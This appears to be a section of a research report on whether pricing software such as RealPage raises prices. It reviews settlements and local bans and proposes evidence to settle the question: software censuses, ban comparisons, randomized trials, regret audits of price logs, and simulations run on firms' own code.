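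The American Antitrust Institute, a non-profit group, asked the Department of Justice to explain how the settlement's terms would significantly limit the sharing of private data (*AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage*, 2026). In May, the government told the court that the settlement fully resolved its concerns (Perlman, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, 2026). In a July filing, the department described the judgment as entered (Department of Justice, 2026).

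Landlords have settled too. In March, a judge approved the government's agreement with Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). Another landlord, LivCor, agreed to pay nine states $7 million (MLex, 2026, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*). CRE Daily's *RealPage Landlords Settle Rent-Fixing Claims for $218M* reports a much larger sum. However, a firm may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, and RealPage denies any wrongdoing.

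None of these settlements decided whether the software raised rents or whether the landlords broke the law. The federal settlement does not count as evidence against RealPage in private lawsuits.

The effect of the new data limits on rents is also unclear. Doane and colleagues expect the limits to remove a source of competition, because landlords will know less about each other's vacancies, while the government expects them to restore competition. If LRO users coordinated without pooling much private data, the limits may make little difference. The settlement allows the department to inspect RealPage's code, so the department could check whether the software counts tenants who move to another client's building as lost.

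## Designing evidence that would settle the question

At least five explanations could account for high prices after competing sellers adopt pricing software. They predict different patterns:

| Explanation | If one seller adopts | If all competitors adopt | When prices change | Quantity sold | Rivals' response to a forced price cut | After sellers remove the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
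| Better forecasting | Its prices rise in booms and fall in slumps | Much the same | At once | Higher in slumps, lower in booms | Small | Prices follow demand less closely |
| Failure to learn | Prices can rise | Prices can rise further | Once the software stops testing prices | Lower | Often none at first | Prices fall, and a seller that switches alone earns more |
| Commitment through fast rules | Prices rise if rivals are slower | Depends on the rules | At once | Lower | A quick cut that ends when the forced cut ends | Prices fall quickly |
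| Common-vendor coordination | No effect | Prices rise among clients of the same vendor | Soon after clients join | Lower | Depends on the vendor's formula | A seller that leaves undercuts the rest |
| Learned punishment | Little effect | Prices rise | Gradually, after a delay | Lower | A sharp cut that outlasts the forced one | Prices fall, but may recover if only one seller changed software |

Sales figures can distinguish better forecasting from the other explanations only if the data include a slump. To distinguish punishment from a rule that quickly follows a rival's price, a researcher could cut one seller's price for a day and then restore it. The rule would raise its price when the rival's price rose, while punishment would continue for a while. Punishment is harder to distinguish from failure to learn. The Q-learning pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited retaliated sharply,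 yet a planned series of price cuts would usually have been profitable.

### A census of pricing software

The least intrusive step is a census of which sellers use which pricing product. For each store, station or building, the census needs to record the product and version, when the seller switched it on and off, the data it used, and how often employees overrode it.

The German gasoline researchers had to infer adoption from prices, and errors compound when they need to identify markets where every competitor adopted. Suppose a fifth of stations use the software, and a test detects 80 percent of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. A fifth of the flagged stations are then false alarms. If adoption and errors are independent across stations, 36 percent of the two-station markets in which both stations are flagged contain at least one false alarm. A true margin increase of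 38 percent under joint adoption would look like about 24 percent.

Competition authorities can demand this information, as the Swedish authorities did from fuel companies. Much of it may already exist for American housing. Under several new local laws, a landlord's liability depends on when each building stopped using competitors' private data. Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026), a law firm's guide for landlords, therefore advises documenting the products, settings and data sources at every property. Courts can order landlords to hand over these records.

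Minneapolis also requires property owners to make a declaration about algorithmic pricing, according to the Montgomery County Office of Legislative Oversight's *RESJ Impact Statement* (2026). An owner breaking the city's ban has little reason to make an honest declaration, so declarations would need spot checks.

A census can show how many markets have joint adoption of pricing software and whether the competitors in them share a vendor, but not whether the software raised prices, because firms choose whether to adopt it.

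### Bans and court-ordered data limits

The main renters' lawsuit against RealPage will not produce a ruling on whether rents rose, because it ended in a settlement of nearly $360 million that a federal court has approved (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Bans on rent-setting software offer another way to find out, since they make landlords stop using it at a time they did not choose. Morgan Lewis lists 14 local bans, 13 of them in force. New York and California also have statewide bans.

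| Place | Ban in force from | Possible comparison | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 14 October 2024 | Seattle, until July 2025 | The AI boom has raised rents |
| Philadelphia | February 2025 | Its suburbs | Only nine months before the federal RealPage settlement |
| San Diego | June 2025 | Its suburbs, until January 2026 | Landlords could still use public data |
| Seattle | July 2025 | Portland, until February 2026 | Only four months before the federal settlement |
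| New York State | 15 December 2025 | New Jersey, except Jersey City and Hoboken | RealPage is challenging the law, so some landlords may have waited |
| California | 1 January 2026 | Neighbouring states | Several cities already had bans |

The federal settlement of November 2025 complicates all these comparisons because it limits RealPage's use of private data in cities without a ban too. Other vendors have made similar changes, and Morgan Lewis notes that some were still making them when several bans took effect. San Francisco's ban was in effect the longest before the settlement, at about 13 months. Researchers should use rents on new leases, because many existing tenants would not have renewed in that time.

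Simply comparing rents before and after a ban on pricing software would be misleading. The Washington Examiner's *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (2026), an opinion piece, links the bans to rent increases of 7.3 percent in New York City and 16.9 percent in San Francisco. But KQED's *This SF Renter Is Trying to Beat the AI-Fueled Housing Boom* attributes San Francisco's increase, which it puts at more than 20 percent in a year, to the AI industry. A ban would change rents by far less than any of these figures. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination added 1.4 percent to the rents charged by landlords using the software. If a third of a city's apartments use it, ending the coordination would lower the average rent by about half a percent.

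A better method compares users with non-users in a city with a ban, then subtracts the same difference in a city without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rents in San Francisco rise by 18 percent at buildings that used the software and by 20 percent at others, while in Seattle they rise by 4 and 4.5 percent. The estimated effect of the ban is

(18 − 20) − (4 − 4.5) = −1.5 percentage points

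The AI boom does not affect this calculation if it raises rents equally at buildings that use the software and buildings that don't. The increases may differ, because the software is more common in new buildings, which well-paid newcomers may prefer. The estimate would also be too small if non-users lowered their rents in response to users. There do not yet seem to be any published estimates of this kind.

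The laws also cover different data, which could help show what raised rents. San Francisco bans only software that uses competitors' non-public data, according to the City of San Francisco's *Algorithmic devices that set rent are prohibited in San Francisco*, while California's law also covers public data (GlobeSt, 2025). If rents dropped after the narrower ban, pooled private data probably mattered. If they dropped only after the broader one, the shared formula is the more likely cause of the high rents, which would help explain why rents rose so much where LRO was common.

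Some landlords have also agreed to change how they set rents, at different times. Greystar promised several states that it would stop using RealPage's software and similar products, according to Common Dreams, and two landlords in Washington, D.C. agreed to change their pricing practices in June (Brown, 2026, *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case*). Researchers could compare these landlords with nearby landlords that kept the software. If the vendor had been coordinating rents, a landlord that left should undercut the remaining clients.

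Any academic with access to rent data could run these comparisons. They test common-vendor coordination, though, and would reveal little about learned punishment.

### Switching software on and off at random

A trial that assigns the software at random avoids the main weakness of both the gasoline study and the bans, because neither local demand nor a firm's plans can influence which markets have the software. The trial should assign whole markets instead of single sellers. If only joint adoption raises prices, switching the software off at one of two competing stations would end the effect at both, so comparing the two stations would not reveal it.

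The number of markets needed in each of two groups is approximately

$$n=2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here Δ is the effect to detect and σ is the standard deviation of margins between markets. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. For a margin effect of 5 percent, and assuming that margins vary between markets with a standard deviation of 20 percent, each group needs

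2 × 7.84 × (20/5)² ≈ 251 markets

Adjusting for data from before the trial reduces the number of markets needed. If a market's earlier margin has a correlation of 0.8 with its margin during the trial, the adjustment multiplies that number by 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which leaves 91 markets per group, or 182 in total.

A single country may not have enough markets even for that. If stations adopt the software independently, as assumed earlier, both stations would use it in only about 32 of Germany's two-station markets. A trial with 16 markets in each group could reliably detect an effect of about 12 percent but not one of 5 percent. It would still be a good test of the published estimate of almost 40 percent.

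Two years would be a reasonable minimum for a trial of learning software, because German margins took more than a year to reach their full level. Switching the software on and off every week could detect the effects of fast rules, which appear at once, but would miss any collusion that takes months to learn.

Switching the software off also removes its forecasts, so a third group of markets could keep the forecasts but lose the data on rivals' prices. If margins fell as much in that group as in markets without any software, better forecasting could not explain the high prices. Fast rules and learned punishment both need rivals' prices, so telling them apart would require forced price cuts. Cutting the price by one cent per litre for a day at a station that sells 3,000 litres a day would cost only €30, not counting extra customers or the rival's response. Forced increases can be more informative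 and would cost little more.

Large chains and software vendors could already run parts of this trial. Zalando's tests of blocking managers' overrides show that some retailers are willing to experiment with their pricing systems. But if rivals agreed when to switch off their software, the agreement could itself raise competition concerns, so an authority would have to choose the markets and supervise the trial. It could make participation a condition of a settlement.

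### Auditing price logs for regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that requires a seller's records but not its software. The audit estimates calibrated regret, the profit a seller left on the table by not replacing each price it charged with a better one:

$$R=\max_{\sigma}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_t(\sigma(p_t))-u_t(p_t)\right]$$

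Here $u_t(p)$ is the profit the seller would have earned at price p in period t, given what its rivals charged. The function σ is a list of replacement prices, such as "1.61 whenever the price was 1.78". In the standard simulated market, two sellers at the competitive price have no regret. If both charge 1.78, each earns 0.323 but could have earned 0.355 by charging 1.61, so each has a regret of 0.032 per period, or 10 percent of its profit.

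The calculation excludes, by design, how rivals would have responded. A seller that keeps its price high for fear of retaliation therefore has high regret, even if it is right to be afraid. A seller that never learned to undercut also has high regret, so an auditor cannot use regret to tell the two apart.

The audit checks each price separately because averaging across prices can hide collusion. In an example by Hartline and colleagues, one seller recognises buyers who won't pay much and charges them 0.30, while it and its rival charge everyone else 0.66. No single price for all buyers would have earned that seller more. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret measures this gain.

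An auditor sees sales only at the price the seller charged, so the log must also record the probability with which the software chose each price. If the software had a 1 percent chance of charging 1.61, the auditor gives the sales at that price a hundred times their normal weight. The 2024 version works only if the software tries every possible price at least occasionally. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement by assuming the worst about prices the software never tries. The auditor assumes that an untried price would have sold as much as the next lower price the seller did try, or that everyone would have bought if the seller tried nothing lower.

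Several kinds of competitive seller could fail such an audit:

- A seller whose software always charges one predictable price has no evidence about lower prices, so the auditor assumes the worst. Fixed-rule repricers could fail for this reason unless their prices vary enough for the auditor to pool nearby periods.
- A gasoline station's costs change daily, while the method looks for one constant cost that would justify all of its prices. An auditor would have to correct for wholesale prices first.
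- A hotel that saves rooms for late guests may seem to charge too much early on, because the formula counts only the current period's profit.
- A slow seller facing a fast one also has regret. In Brown and MacKay's example, the slow seller could have earned more by cutting its price if its rival's had stayed the same. The fast seller has no regret at all, so the audit would fail the seller *without* the fast software.

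Hartline and colleagues accept that sellers who optimise badly will fail, but argue that a profit-seeking firm has little reason to use software that does not optimise. This argument is fair for large retailers but less so for a small shop with a free repricer.

Colluding sellers can also pass if the auditor doesn't know their costs. In the 2025 paper's simulation, two memoryless Q-learning programs settled at prices of about 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 at the most profitable single-round equilibrium. One seller's regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a pass mark of 0.006, it would pass if the auditor considered a cost of 0.30 plausible. In the standard market, a price of 1.78 looks perfectly competitive to an auditor who accepts a cost of 1.35 instead of 1.

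The amount of data is another obstacle. The guarantee in both papers requires

$$T\ge 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi}+1\right)^2$$

periods, where k is the number of prices, p̄ the highest price, α the acceptable error rate, π the lowest probability with which the software charges any price it uses, and r the regret a seller may have and still be sure of passing. A seller is sure to fail, at the same error rate, only at 2r. With the 15 standard prices, an error rate of 5 percent and a minimum probability of 1 percent, the audit would need more than 600 billion periods to be sure of failing a seller at 1.78. That is over a million years at one price a minute. The formula allows for the worst possible demand, and in the 2025 simulation a million periods gave estimates that roughly tracked true regret. An authority that relied on such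 estimates would, however, give up the guarantee.

Authorities could require firms to keep these logs, and marketplaces such as Amazon already hold every seller's prices and sales, though not the probabilities. Gasoline is probably the best market to start with because wholesale costs are well known. A test in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* needs only the two sellers' prices, which it compares with those of simulated Q-learning programs. But it assumes that the sellers use Q-learning, and perhaps few do.

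### Running the firm's own code

An investigator with access to pricing software can test what it would charge in situations that have not occurred. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) studies the case where an authority can query frozen copies of both sellers' programs but knows nothing about demand or costs. The authority draws a map with one point for each pair of prices and an arrow from each point to the pair the programs would charge next.

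With three possible prices, two programs can set nine pairs of prices. In a competitive example, all nine pairs lead straight to the low price. In the collusive examples, the programs have to pass through a pair of low prices before they return to the high one. This creates a bottleneck in the map, and the bottleneck's size can serve as a warning sign. In 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with 15 prices, three measures of this kind had correlations with the profit-gain index of 0.57 to 0.67 in absolute value.

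Even a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in profits unexplained. The measures also miss punishments that never end. Eschenbaum and Meylahn's method classes 28 of the 101 possible equilibria in the three-price market as competitive, but 27 of those 28 include a high price sustained by permanent punishment. Commercial software may also use stock levels, weather and dozens of other inputs, so an investigator could not map every situation.

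A bottleneck shows how prices recover, but not whether undercutting would pay. To find that out, the investigator needs a simulation fitted to the firm's own market:

1. Copy each competitor's software, settings and learned estimates on a fixed date.
2. Feed the copies recorded market data and check that they return the prices the firms actually charged.
3. Estimate demand and costs from earlier sales, using several models in case one is wrong.
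4. Force price cuts and increases, then search for the most profitable planned series of cuts. Run the search once with the rivals' programs frozen and once with them still learning.
5. Register predictions before looking at later prices, and compare them with the predictions of a competitive model.

The second step guards against software that behaves differently under test. Hartline and colleagues mention Volkswagen's emissions scandal and warn that a test covers only a small share of the inputs a program may receive. Reading a neural network's source code is no substitute for running it, because the code gives little information about how the network behaves.

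The fifth step bears most directly on this report's question because it tests whether a simulation can predict a real market. The predictions should cover events for which the explanations imply different outcomes, such as a rival changing its software. Researchers could still register a forecast for Rockville, Maryland, where a ban takes effect on 1 January 2027, although one small city will yield little data.

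Very few people have this kind of access. Brazil's CADE has the source code of Aprix, and the US Justice Department can inspect RealPage's. Both products make recommendations that managers may reject, so a simulation would have to include the managers' decisions. It would also need the software of every important competitor, which an authority may have to obtain from several vendors. The firms could do much of the testing themselves, but an outsider would have to check that they tested the version they use.

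### Results that should change minds

A sceptic should accept that learned collusion occurs in real markets if, in a randomised trial, margins rose gradually and only where all competitors used learning software. The competitors should have different vendors, to rule out coordination through a shared vendor. Running their code should then show that rivals punish price cuts and that even the best-planned series of cuts loses money. If those runs also predict later prices better than the competitive model does, the remaining alternative explanations would be hard to defend. The German margins alone should not persuade a sceptic, because fast price matching could produce the same pattern.

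A reader alarmed about learned collusion would have good reason to worry much less if a two-year trial in about 180 markets with joint adoption found no effect, and if tests of the most widely used products found that undercutting is profitable and that the software learns to do it. Under the assumptions above, the trial's margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points, so an estimate near zero would rule out a 5 percent increase. A null result from 32 markets, or from a trial that lasted only a few weeks, would not justify worrying less.

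Some results should change the minds of both the alarmed reader and the sceptic. If margins rose because sellers used fast pricing rules or shared a vendor, the alarmed reader would be right that algorithms raised prices, but the sceptic would be right to doubt that they did so by learning to punish rivals. The remedy would then be to limit how quickly sellers respond to rivals or what a vendor may do with its clients' data, since rules about how programs learn would achieve little.
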